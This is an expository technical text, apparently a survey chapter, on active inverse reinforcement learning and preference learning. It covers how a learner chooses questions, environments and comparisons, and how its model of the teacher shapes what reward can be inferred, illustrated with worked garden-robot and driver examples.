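Lopes and colleagues used a different score when they introduced active inverse reinforcement learning in 2009. Their learner asks what the teacher would do in the state where it is least sure of her action probabilities, according to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025). That paper gives a counterexample in which this method wastes a question. In one state, the better action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. In a second state, each of two actions is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner doesn't know which is better. At β = 2, the first state scores 1.0 and the second 0.86, so the learner asks about the first. But the teacher would take the better action there more than 99.9% of the time whether it is worth 5 or 7,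 so her answer would reveal almost nothing.

In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues applied active learning to comparisons. Their learner constructs two trajectories for the person to compare, choosing the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the consistent set. A noisy teacher's answer never rules out a reward completely, so "volume" here means probability weight. If an answer had a 12% chance under some reward, it removes 88% of that reward's weight. A question's score is the average weight removed by whichever answer removes less.

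Volume removal works well if the teacher makes no mistakes, because the best question then splits the consistent set in half. With a noisy teacher, it can overrate uninformative questions. The question about the whole bed scores 0.50 and the one about the corner 0.44, but these scores greatly understate the difference between them. A comparison of two identical routes also scores 0.50, the highest possible score. Every reward gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer halves the weight of every reward, and rescaling restores the original distribution.

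Bıyık and colleagues addressed this problem in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) by using information gain instead. For two identical routes, both terms of the formula are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The second term also lowers the score of any question the teacher would find hard to answer, so the learner tends to ask questions she can answer clearly.

### Asking only what the apprentice needs to know

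When a builder needs only a good policy, much of the ambiguity about the reward is harmless, and asking about it wastes the teacher's time. Bajgar and colleagues therefore designed a score called PAC-EIG, which measures expected information gain about the mistakes of an apprentice, the policy the learner would currently follow. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice's expected return is within ε of the best achievable.

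For each state and alternative action, the learner considers how much the apprentice would lose by taking its own action instead of the alternative and then acting optimally. It classes this loss as zero, smaller than ε(1 − γ), or larger. The threshold contains 1 − γ because a loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to ε over an endless trip. To score a starting state, the learner samples rewards from its current distribution, simulates the demonstrations that a teacher with each reward would give from that state, and estimates how much they would reveal about which class each loss belongs to.

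Bajgar and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches a PAC policy after a finite expected number of demonstrations, even with a noisy teacher. While no policy meets the PAC condition, there must be some state where the apprentice has a probability of at least δ/|S| of making a mistake that costs ε(1 − γ) or more, where |S| is the number of states. A teacher behaves differently depending on whether the apprentice's action is right or seriously wrong, so a demonstration there yields at least a certain minimum of information:

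δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

Here |A| is the number of actions. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it cannot keep gaining this much information forever. Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. When β = 0, the teacher acts at random and reveals nothing, so the minimum gain is zero and there is no guaranteed limit.

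The limit is far too loose for planning how many demonstrations to collect. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 1.5 trillion. In experiments on a random grid of 100 squares with β = 4, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the apprentice visits often reached a PAC policy with ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries. Plain PAC-EIG did no better there than two other methods, so the improvement came from the weighting.

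Bajgar and colleagues also found a serious failure in a heuristic that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, which asks for demonstrations that pass through states where the teacher's next action is hard to predict. They tested it on a grid with a "jail", a square that the agent can never leave. All actions in jail are equally good, so the teacher chooses among them at random, which makes her next action as unpredictable as possible. The heuristic chose the jail every time, and the learner learned nothing useful. PAC-EIG and a similar score for information about the reward itself both led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 random versions of the test.

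### 958, 563 or 413 questions

Asking fewer questions matters most when each one takes a person real effort. Park and Collins study robots that assist people physically, such as exoskeletons. A user has to try two settings to compare them, which Park and Collins estimate takes two minutes per question. The user's reward depends on outcomes such as fatigue, and the outcomes a setting will produce in a given person are unknown in advance. The learner therefore needs two models, one that predicts outcomes from settings and one that predicts preferences from outcomes.

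This makes ordinary information gain less reliable, because the most informative pair of outcomes may be one the robot can't yet produce on purpose. Park and Collins propose boundary lookahead. The learner first collects a set of settings that the user might or might not prefer to the current one. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible outcomes and answers, updates both models as if they had occurred, and calculates how much information about the collected settings would still be missing. It then asks the question that should leave the least missing.

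They tested the method on 30 simulated users, each with a randomly generated, nonlinear reward over eight outcomes. They measured the preference error, which is how often the learnt reward predicts the wrong preference for a new pair. Reaching an error of 10% took an estimated 958 questions chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain and 413 chosen by boundary lookahead. Boundary lookahead would save a person 18.2 hours compared with random choice, but its 413 questions would still take almost 14 hours. Much of this effort goes into pairs with similar rewards. When the test contained only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached 10% after about 50 questions.

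Information gain did worse than random choice on the pairs with the largest differences in reward and when the number of outcomes was highest. Park and Collins think that in a space with many dimensions, the learner tends to ask about regions where it has almost no data. Rewards that fit the existing answers differ widely there, so questions about those regions score well, but the answers may help little with the comparisons that matter.

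Choosing good questions also did not help a reward model that was too simple. When Park and Collins replaced their flexible model with a linear one, which gives each outcome a fixed weight, the error levelled off above 10%. Suppose a user prefers a medium level of support to a low or a high one. No weight on support gets both comparisons right, because a positive weight ranks high above medium and a negative weight ranks low above medium. More answers bring the learner closer to the best linear reward, but that reward still makes mistakes.

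All these figures come from simulation. Park and Collins have not yet tried the method on people, whose mistakes and changes of mind may differ from the simulated ones.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Companies that train chatbots can generate many answers to each request, but can pay people to compare only some of them. Results are mixed on whether actively selecting which answers to compare helps, partly because researchers do this for different purposes.

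*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts with a reward model that only has to predict which of two answers people prefer. Suppose the model estimates the difference in reward at 3 ± 2 for one pair of answers and 0.3 ± 1 for another. The first range, 1 to 5, is entirely positive, so the preferred answer is already clear, while the second range includes zero, so either answer could be the preferred one. Many methods would still choose to ask about the first pair because its margin of error is larger. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm instead subtracts the absolute value of the estimate from the margin of error. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.7, so the algorithm chooses the second.

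Their rule can save many questions when only a few pairs are close in reward. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small reward difference g and the rest with a difference of 1. The number of questions grows as d + 1/g² under their rule, and as d/g² under a rule based only on the margin of error. With 100 pairs and g = 0.1, these expressions are 200 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. On a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic, their rule led to more accurate predictions of new comparisons than random selection and four other methods, on average over 50 runs.

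One of those methods, D-optimal design, chooses pairs that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data fix the model's parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this as a theoretically grounded alternative to rules of thumb. In Zhao and Jun's test, it did well at first but then improved slowly. They attribute this to the fact that it does not use the answers already received.

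Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a much larger reduction in the comparisons needed in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on fewer than 20,000 comparisons, and it did as well as one trained in the standard way on 200,000. They put the gains in earlier work at two to five times. Their learner chooses which answers to compare by using disagreement among a group of reward models as a sign of uncertainty. However, the tenfold reduction does not measure the benefit of better questions alone, because they also updated the language model continually as comparisons arrived and changed the training rule to keep it stable. A larger AI model simulated the human choices, using exactly the Bradley–Terry rule that the learner assumed. They also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation.

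*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gathered answers from 30 language models and compared several ways of choosing pairs, with another AI model as the judge. Two new methods, which look for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, did best overall. The data they produced matched or beat earlier datasets with as little as a sixth of the comparisons. Zhao and Jun had a different task, choosing among existing pairs to learn which answer people prefer in each, which may explain why they seem to reach the opposite conclusion and look for pairs that are hard to call. *ActiveUltraFeedback* chooses which pairs to create and also trains the language model directly on them. A clear contrast between a good and a bad answer can be a useful training example even when the judge's verdict is predictable.

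In other tests, active selection barely beat random choice or did worse. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method first picked the requests on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. The win rate was how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained to avoid harmful answers, one judge gave a win rate of 61.5% with active selection and 60.9% with random selection, while another gave 66.4% with active selection and 85.1% with random selection.

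Active selection did offer some protection against training failures. With one small model and one judge, random selection reduced average accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 percentage points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The benefit was much smaller for stronger models. Active selection was also slow, since each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies the labels, but it might be worthwhile if each label requires a doctor to read two long answers.

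Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the current model's own answers are already good training material. Their results may differ from those of Melikidze and colleagues partly because 30 models offer a wider range of answers to choose from than a single small one. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Still, *ActiveDPO* (2025) likewise finds that selection methods perform more alike with larger models, and expects the same with very noisy data. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends an information-gain method when the budget for labels is tight and a different method when it is practically unlimited. A builder should therefore run a small trial against random selection before adopting a more elaborate method.

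### When a false teacher model chooses the questions

Every score in this section depends on a model of the teacher. A wrong model affects both how the learner interprets answers and which answers it collects. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) call this a double impact in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*.

The flower bed example shows how this happens. Suppose the teacher is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, but the learner believes that she never makes mistakes. If crossing the whole bed is as bad as 3 extra minutes of walking, she would be indifferent between crossing and a 3-minute detour. She could choose either, so the learner calculates a gain of 0.67 bits from asking about the whole bed. For the corner, it expects her to cut across if crossing the whole bed is as bad as 1 extra minute and to go round otherwise, so it calculates a gain of 0.92 bits. It therefore asks about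 the corner, where the true gain is only 0.03 bits.

The learner then misreads the answer. Even if crossing the bed is really as bad for the teacher as losing 5 minutes, she will say 32% of the time that the robot may clip the corner. The learner would take this answer as proof that crossing is only as bad as losing 1 minute, and would permanently rule out the other two rewards. A learner with the right model of the teacher would have asked about the whole bed and treated a surprising answer as weak evidence.

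Tang and colleagues analyse such errors for models that predict a number. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best prediction that the model could make with ideal data, and f̂ the prediction it has learnt so far. The mean squared error is

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)],

where E is the average over the cases that the model will meet in use. The first term is the error that remains because the model is wrong, and no choice of questions can change it. The second comes from having limited data. The third depends on whether the two errors point the same way. If the best available prediction is 1 too high and the learnt one is another 0.5 higher, the squared error is 2.25. If the learnt prediction is 0.5 lower instead, the errors partly cancel and the squared error is only 0.25.

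Ordinary information gain ignores the third term and whether the questions resemble the situations the system will face. Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that is proportional to the largest ratio of a situation's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If one kind of route makes up 10% of the robot's trips but only 1% of its questions, this ratio is at least 10. Their correction adds two terms to the information gain. One favours questions that represent the system's future use, and the other favours questions whose answers should counteract the model's existing error. In their experiments, this worked better than information gain alone, representativeness alone or the two combined. The second added term is the hardest to apply because the learner has to estimate the model's error, which nobody can observe directly.

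A simpler precaution is to assume more noise. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found that bias in the choice of questions tends to accompany a false model, and that models which assume more variation in the data are less affected. For the robot, this suggests assuming a moderate β instead of a perfect teacher. The learner then avoids questions that only a very reliable teacher could answer, and doesn't discard a reward because of one surprising answer. If the teacher is very reliable, the learner will ask some extra questions.

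Sometimes the learner's model of the reward leaves out outcomes that users care about. In Park and Collins's simulations, such omissions raised the preference error sharply, while including irrelevant outcomes raised it only a little. They advise builders to keep any outcome that could plausibly matter. The learner can't identify missing outcomes itself, because it computes information gain only about the rewards it considers possible. If it doesn't model noise near the house, no question will score well for what it could reveal about the user's preferences about noise.

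### What no choice of questions can settle

Asking a different question can resolve some ambiguity that repeating the same one would leave. In the earlier example of the unknown β, the learner kept asking about the same two routes. Since one unit of reward was worth one minute of delay, it could instead ask about two routes that are identical except that one takes a minute longer. The teacher would pick the faster route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), so how often she did so would reveal β. This works only if she is equally reliable in both kinds of comparison, so it fails for teachers whose attention varies.

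Partial identifiability is different because it affects every question the learner can ask. The driver's turn each evening is equally likely under the reward that counts only the view and the one that counts only traffic, so observing it leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. A learner that considered only these two rewards would calculate an information gain of zero for every evening it could observe. If its prior favoured the view by nine to one, it would still be 90% confident in the view after watching her for a thousand evenings.

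A builder can also use this calculation to decide when to stop asking. If every available question has a gain close to zero but the remaining rewards still imply different behavior for the system, more questions of that kind will not help. The learner then has to ask the teacher for a different kind of feedback or observe her in a different environment, which it may also be able to choose.

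## Asking for demonstrations in new environments and for other kinds of feedback

A week of roadworks on the river road might show whether the driver likes the view or the light traffic. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much a learner could find out if it could make such changes itself. They assumed the teacher always behaves optimally and the reward depends only on the state.

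No experiment can remove all the ambiguity. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, doesn't change the teacher's behaviour in any environment. A reward of zero everywhere also remains possible. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, much like the choice between counting in dollars or cents. They call the rest experimental unidentifiability. It arises when two rewards produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would produce different behaviour in another.

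In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right and even how much y is worth. Suppose x is now 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If its discount factor is 0.8 per step, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x.

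### How few environments are enough

If the learner can choose any dynamics, the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error it will accept. Amin and Singh's procedure starts with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The learner pairs up the states and lets the teacher either stay where she is or move to the partner state, and her choice shows which she values more. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

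For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. It adjusts α by binary search until it finds the value at which the teacher would be indifferent. With 100 states, about 7 experiments find the best state, 7 more find the worst, and another 7 estimate the rewards of all the others to within 1% of the range between the worst and best. These 21 environments give the learner the same information as choices between lotteries, but the teacher never has to answer a question about odds.

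Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume a learner can control the dynamics so freely. When a learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, they recommend a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to remove the most volume from the consistent set, however the teacher behaves. If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume in at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume. When V is a thousand times ε, this bound is about 7n.

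Amin and Singh tested the rule in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the learner could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. A learner that saw the agent in a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they found.

The learner can also keep the dynamics fixed and change the task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the teacher's reward into an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy on the road, and a known part that belongs to the task, such as a bonus for parking. To find the unknown part, the learner lets the teacher choose, in each state, between staying and moving to a reference state worth zero, and it varies the bonus for staying. If she stays when the bonus is 0.4, the state itself must be worth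 at least −0.4 to her. The learner can run a binary search in all states at once, so if their values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. Because the size of the bonus is known, the learner can also recover the scale of the reward, leaving only an additive constant undetermined.

Usually the tasks come from daily life and the learner has to take them as they are. Amin and colleagues therefore also studied a learner that proposes a policy for each task and sees a demonstration only if its proposal would cost the teacher more than ε. It keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards, acts on the one at the centre, and cuts the ellipsoid in half after each mistake. For a reward with d unknown numbers, it makes at most

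2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes in total, however unhelpful the order of the tasks. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1,065. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows as d log(1/ε) in the worst case. The learner may never identify the reward this way. If the same task keeps coming back, it learns nothing new, but it can simply copy the first demonstration.

### What two environments settle

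An entropy-regularised expert reveals more about the reward in each environment than an optimal one, so fewer environments are needed. Two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to Cao and colleagues and to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022). These results assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly and that the expert can reach every part of the environment.

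The smallest case has two states and two actions. The garden robot is either in the courtyard or in the street, with a gate between them, and in each place the teacher can have it stay or try the gate. The reward depends on the state and the action, so it consists of four numbers. As long as the gate works, her demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping, which leaves two unknown numbers, the potentials of the courtyard and the street. The middle column shows how shaping changes the four rewards when the discount rate is 0.9 and the potentials are 0 and 10. The last column shows the changes from the same potentials in another environment, where the gate jams half the time and the robot stays where it was.

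| Step | Working gate | Jamming gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the courtyard | 0 | 0 |
| Try the gate from the courtyard | 9 | 4.5 |
| Stay in the street | −1 | −1 |
| Try the gate from the street | −10 | −5.5 |

A change to the reward is undetectable in both environments only if it is shaping in both. Let a and b be the potentials of the courtyard and the street. Staying changes the reward by −0.1a in the courtyard and −0.1b in the street, whether or not the gate jams, so the potentials must be the same in both environments. Trying the gate from the courtyard changes the reward by 0.9b − a if the gate works and by 0.45a + 0.45b − a if it jams half the time. These are equal only if a = b. All four rewards then change by −0.1a, so the only undetectable change is adding the same constant to every reward.

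An entropy-regularised teacher with β = 1 tries the gate half the time in both environments if all four of her rewards are zero. If her rewards are 0, 9, −1 and −10, she also tries a working gate half the time, because the 9 for going out exactly offsets the later losses in the street. With a jamming gate, however, she collects 9 for every attempt from the courtyard but incurs the losses only when the gate opens, so she tries it 69% of the time from the courtyard and 31% of the time from the street.

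The general condition has the same form. Let E₁ and E₂ denote averages over the next state S′ in the two environments. A change to the reward survives both if there are potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that

γE₁[Φ₁(S′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(S′)] − Φ₂(s) for every state and action.

The two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the equations' only solutions are constant potentials. With |S| states, the equations are linear in 2|S| unknowns, so they must have rank 2|S| − 1. Changing the discount rate can also remove ambiguity. In the example, a second teacher who has the same reward but discounts at 0.8 would be enough, even with the gate working.

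Some changes of environment are not enough to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose roadworks make the driver's progress uncertain at some junctions north of a river, but never affect whether she crosses it. Suppose also that the shaping gives every northern junction a potential of 0 and every southern one a potential of 10. The roadworks only change which northern junction she reaches next, so the average potential stays the same, and demonstrations in both environments cannot rule out this shaping. The learner could still go wrong if a bridge later became unreliable.

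Two environments that differ enough in principle may still be too similar to be useful in practice. Suppose the street's potential is 1 instead of 10. The teacher then tries the jamming gate from the courtyard 52% of the time, and it takes about 2,300 observed choices there to reduce the 95% margin of error to the difference from 50%. If the gate were locked, she would try it 71% of the time, and about 22 choices would be enough. Villin and colleagues describe a result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that measures how different two environments are by the angle between the sets of changes that each leaves free, ignoring the constant that they always share. This angle is 2.7 degrees between the working gate and the jamming gate, and 42 degrees between the working gate and the locked one.

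All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the outcome, as with the muddy path, the learner must infer the reward for each outcome from average rewards across outcomes. Demonstrations with mud half the time and demonstrations with mud one time in ten give two different averages, which is enough for two outcomes. Steps with many possible outcomes generally require more environments. Demonstrations in new environments can't rule out ordinary potential shaping in this case, but such shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal under any dynamics, as long as the discount rate stays the same.

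### Letting the learner choose the environment

Villin and colleagues use these identification results to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their learner is given a fixed list of environments and tries to find a reward that works well in all of them. The reward must be a weighted sum of features, such as time spent and flowers damaged. The learner is given these features and β, but not the weights.

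For each environment, the learner calculates an information matrix, which measures how strongly the teacher's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the weights. A change that amounts to potential shaping has no effect on her behaviour, so the environment contributes no information about it. Adding up the matrices for the demonstrations collected so far shows which combinations of weights the learner already knows well. The gain of a possible next environment is then

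gain = max over v of (vᵀI_new v) / (vᵀI_so far v),

where v is a direction in which the weights could change, I_new is the environment's matrix and I_so far is the total. Suppose the robot has 50 units of information about flowers and 2 about mud. An environment that offers 20 units about flowers and none about mud has a gain of 20/50, or 0.4. One that offers 5 about flowers and 1 about mud has a gain of 1/2, so the learner prefers it although it offers less information in total.

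This rule suits transfer because an environment's gain also limits the loss from using the learnt reward there. Once the estimate is good enough, the expected return that the robot loses is at most the gain times a measure of the remaining statistical error. The environment with the largest gain, where there is most left to learn, is therefore also the one where the robot could lose the most.

The learner needs a rough estimate of the weights before it can calculate the gains reliably, so it first requests demonstrations from each environment in turn. After this warm-up, it starts choosing environments. Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the worst loss across the list falls roughly as 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds and each round has a limited number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the length of the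 warm-up but not this rate. If the learner kept cycling through the environments instead, the paper's upper limit on the loss would grow with the number of environments, because most demonstrations might add no new information. With 100 environments and 10 identifiable weights, the limit for cycling is about ten times the limit for choosing.

In the simulations, choosing the environments helped most when some differed more than others. One test used 100 mazes with 49 squares each and three goals of unknown value. A learner that chose mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. A learner that used a third of its demonstrations for a warm-up before choosing caught up only after about 60.

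In another test, Villin and colleagues used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After the learner had received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, they measured its worst loss in 1,000 environments it had never seen. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100.

| How the learner got its demonstrations | Ten environments about equally different | Some similar, some isolated |
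|---|---|---|
| Chose from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then chose | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Took turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Stayed in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments were about equally different, using several of them reduced the loss far more than choosing among them did. In such a case, a builder who finds the calculations for choosing too complicated would do almost as well by using each environment in turn. When all ten environments revealed the same information, choosing among them made no difference.

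The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularised expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same to her. The locked gate was informative for a similar reason.

The guarantee covers the version with a warm-up, but the version without one did better in nearly every test. Villin and colleagues suspect that their theory requires a longer warm-up than the learner needs, and nobody can calculate the required length in advance because it depends on the unknown weights. They also tried choosing all the environments before seeing any demonstrations, which would suit a teacher who is available only once. This worked fairly well in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than taking turns. All the teachers were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly, so we don't yet know how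 much of a human teacher's time the method would save.

Villin and colleagues do analyse a teacher who departs slightly from the model. If she behaves as though she had a slightly different reward, the learner's worst loss rises by an amount proportional to the loss that her own behaviour causes, and no number of demonstrations removes it. A wrong β is a special case, because it only rescales the reward. The extra loss then grows at most in proportion to

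(true β / assumed β − 1)²,

so an error of 20% can cost four times as much as an error of 10%. The result holds only for small departures, and the same slightly different reward must explain her behaviour in every environment.

### Combining kinds of feedback

A different kind of feedback can reduce reward ambiguity, as a new environment can. Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can separate some pair of rewards that the other cannot. They prove that combining such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. A reward must fit both sources to remain in the consistent set, so each source can rule out rewards that fit the other.

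On the muddy path, the demonstrations were consistent with any rewards for muddy and clean wheels that averaged −1. Now suppose the teacher also compares single steps and never makes a mistake. She prefers a clean step to a muddy one, and is indifferent between a clean step and no step. These answers alone can't show how much she minds mud, but combined with the demonstrations, they show that a clean step is worth 0 and a muddy one −2.

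Adding a second source of feedback does not always help. If β is known, unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trips reveal everything about the reward that unlimited demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational teacher in the same environment would. The demonstrations may still be useful when comparisons are few, but they can't reduce the ambiguity that remains after unlimited comparisons. Skalse and colleagues caution that most data sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

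Companies rarely ask people to compare chatbot answers to different requests, such as an answer about tax and an answer about recipes. Such comparisons may provide the missing information, because they would put the rewards for different requests on one scale. But the comparisons are odd, and people may judge how interesting the topics are instead of how good the answers are.

### Fixed environments and changing teachers

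A builder often can't alter the environment. For example, nobody will close a road just to learn why one driver likes it, but a learner can wait until the council closes it for other reasons. The builder can also leave the environment unchanged and offer the teacher bonuses. Amin and colleagues show that this identifies the reward only if the available policies differ enough in how much time they spend in each state. If every route keeps the robot in the courtyard for the same length of time, no bonus will reveal how the teacher values the courtyard. Not knowing this is harmless until someone builds a route that avoids the courtyard.

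The same limit applies to a list of environments. Villin and colleagues prove that when the robot moves to an environment outside the list, part of its loss may depend on weights that no listed environment reveals. Only adding a suitable environment to the list can reduce that part, so a builder who expects the gate to jam in use should include a jamming gate in the demonstrations.

Every result about several environments also assumes that the teacher stays the same when the environment changes. A driver who knows that roadworks will last a week may sit in the queue out of habit, but would soon find another route if they lasted a year. The learner would then overestimate how much she likes the view. A teacher may also be less reliable in an unfamiliar environment, which amounts to a lower β there. The guarantee for teachers who depart slightly from the model does not cover this, because no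 single reward then explains her behaviour everywhere.

She must also know how the new environment works. Suppose her rewards are 0, 9, −1 and −10, but she has not noticed that the gate jams, so she still tries it half the time from either side. The learner, whose model includes the jam, receives the same even split in both environments and infers that she doesn't care where the robot goes. Showing her the faulty gate before she starts and discarding her first few attempts would make this mistake less likely.

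## Assuming more about the teacher

A builder who can't change the environment or ask a different kind of question can still learn more from the same data by assuming more about how the teacher produced them. Suppose the garden robot's teacher sends it around the flower bed, which takes three minutes longer than driving across. Depending on the teacher model, the builder might conclude that she considers crossing the bed at least as bad as three minutes of delay, that she considers it exactly as bad as five minutes, or that she wanted to show the robot something.

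### A teacher who never makes a mistake

If the teacher is optimal, she takes only actions with the highest Q-value, so seeing her go round once rules out every reward under which crossing is less bad than losing three minutes. Seeing it again rules out nothing more, so crossing could still be as bad as losing three minutes or three hundred. If she also takes every optimal action some of the time but never crosses, then crossing can't be exactly as bad as losing three minutes.

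This assumption suits a builder with very few demonstrations, because each one permanently rules out some candidate rewards. It also makes the learner very sensitive to mistakes. If the teacher is distracted on one trip in a hundred and drives across the bed, the learner infers that she is indifferent between crossing it and avoiding it, as with the driver who took both roads. It would infer the same if she had crossed on fifty trips.

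Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal. In many tasks, people can't tell what the best behaviour is. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) designed the delivery game in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* so that players could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares, and they consider this typical of many common tasks. Assuming an optimal teacher is more plausible when the teacher has few options and can see where each one leads.

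### What mistakes reveal

Now suppose the teacher is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and goes round the bed on 88% of trips. She then values going round over crossing by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 minutes, so crossing the bed is as bad to her as losing about 5 minutes. Assuming an optimal teacher gave only a lower limit on this penalty. In larger environments, the Boltzmann model determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution.

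The extra information comes from her mistakes. For a choice between two options, we can write any model of this kind as

P(A over B) = F(r_A − r_B),

where F rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the options are equally good. If the builder knows F, and F rises steadily, each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward. For a flawless teacher, F jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which is why noisy comparisons can determine more than flawless ones.

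But the size of the difference depends on the assumed shape of F. The Boltzmann rule uses the logistic curve. Another common choice is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The table scales the two curves so that a 73% majority implies the same difference under both.

| Share choosing the better option | Advantage under logistic noise (minutes) | Advantage under normal noise (minutes) |
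|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The curves are nearly the same for close calls and differ more for clear ones, where mistakes are too rare to show which curve is right. Other kinds of noise make it even harder to infer how much better one option is. If the teacher presses the wrong button 1% of the time no matter how much the options differ, a 99% majority fits any sufficiently large advantage. If all her mistakes are of this kind, her answers show only which option she prefers. Skalse and colleagues warn that many kinds of noise do not reveal the sizes of differences as Boltzmann noise does. Their result also requires the exact probability for every pair, which means asking about each pair many times. A company that collects one answer per pair has to estimate these probabilities by pooling answers from pairs that its reward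 model treats as similar.

A builder can keep part of the benefit without knowing the shape of F, by assuming only that F is the same for every pair. A majority of 88% on one pair and 73% on another still shows that the first difference is larger. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two differences are equal, so the difference between A and C is twice as large as either. With enough pairs, such comparisons determine the relative sizes of the differences without a formula for the noise. This method fails when teachers pay more attention to some pairs than to others, because F then varies between pairs.

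Economists and psychologists have long used the Boltzmann rule, which Knox and colleagues note is called the Luce–Shepard choice rule in those fields. The rule plausibly assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are nearly equally good. But the numbers in the table also depend on the exact curve and on a value of β chosen in advance, and both are much harder to justify.

### A teacher who wants to be understood

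Both models describe a teacher who behaves as if nobody were watching. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may behave differently. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats learning as a game between a person and a robot. Milli and Dragan explain in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that both players receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function. In a simple version, the person gives demonstrations and the robot then acts on what it has learnt. She benefits when the robot acts well, so she has a reason to choose informative demonstrations.

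Suppose the garden robot doesn't know whether its wheels would damage the lawn. The paved path to the shed takes four minutes, and a route over the lawn takes five. An optimal teacher who ignores the robot's learning takes the path whether the lawn is sturdy or fragile, so the robot can't learn which it is from any number of her demonstrations. A teacher who wants to be understood stays on the path if her lawn is fragile, but crosses the lawn if it is sturdy, to show the robot that it is. The detour takes her one extra minute, and the robot saves 40 minutes if crossing the lawn later shortens 20 other trips by two minutes each.

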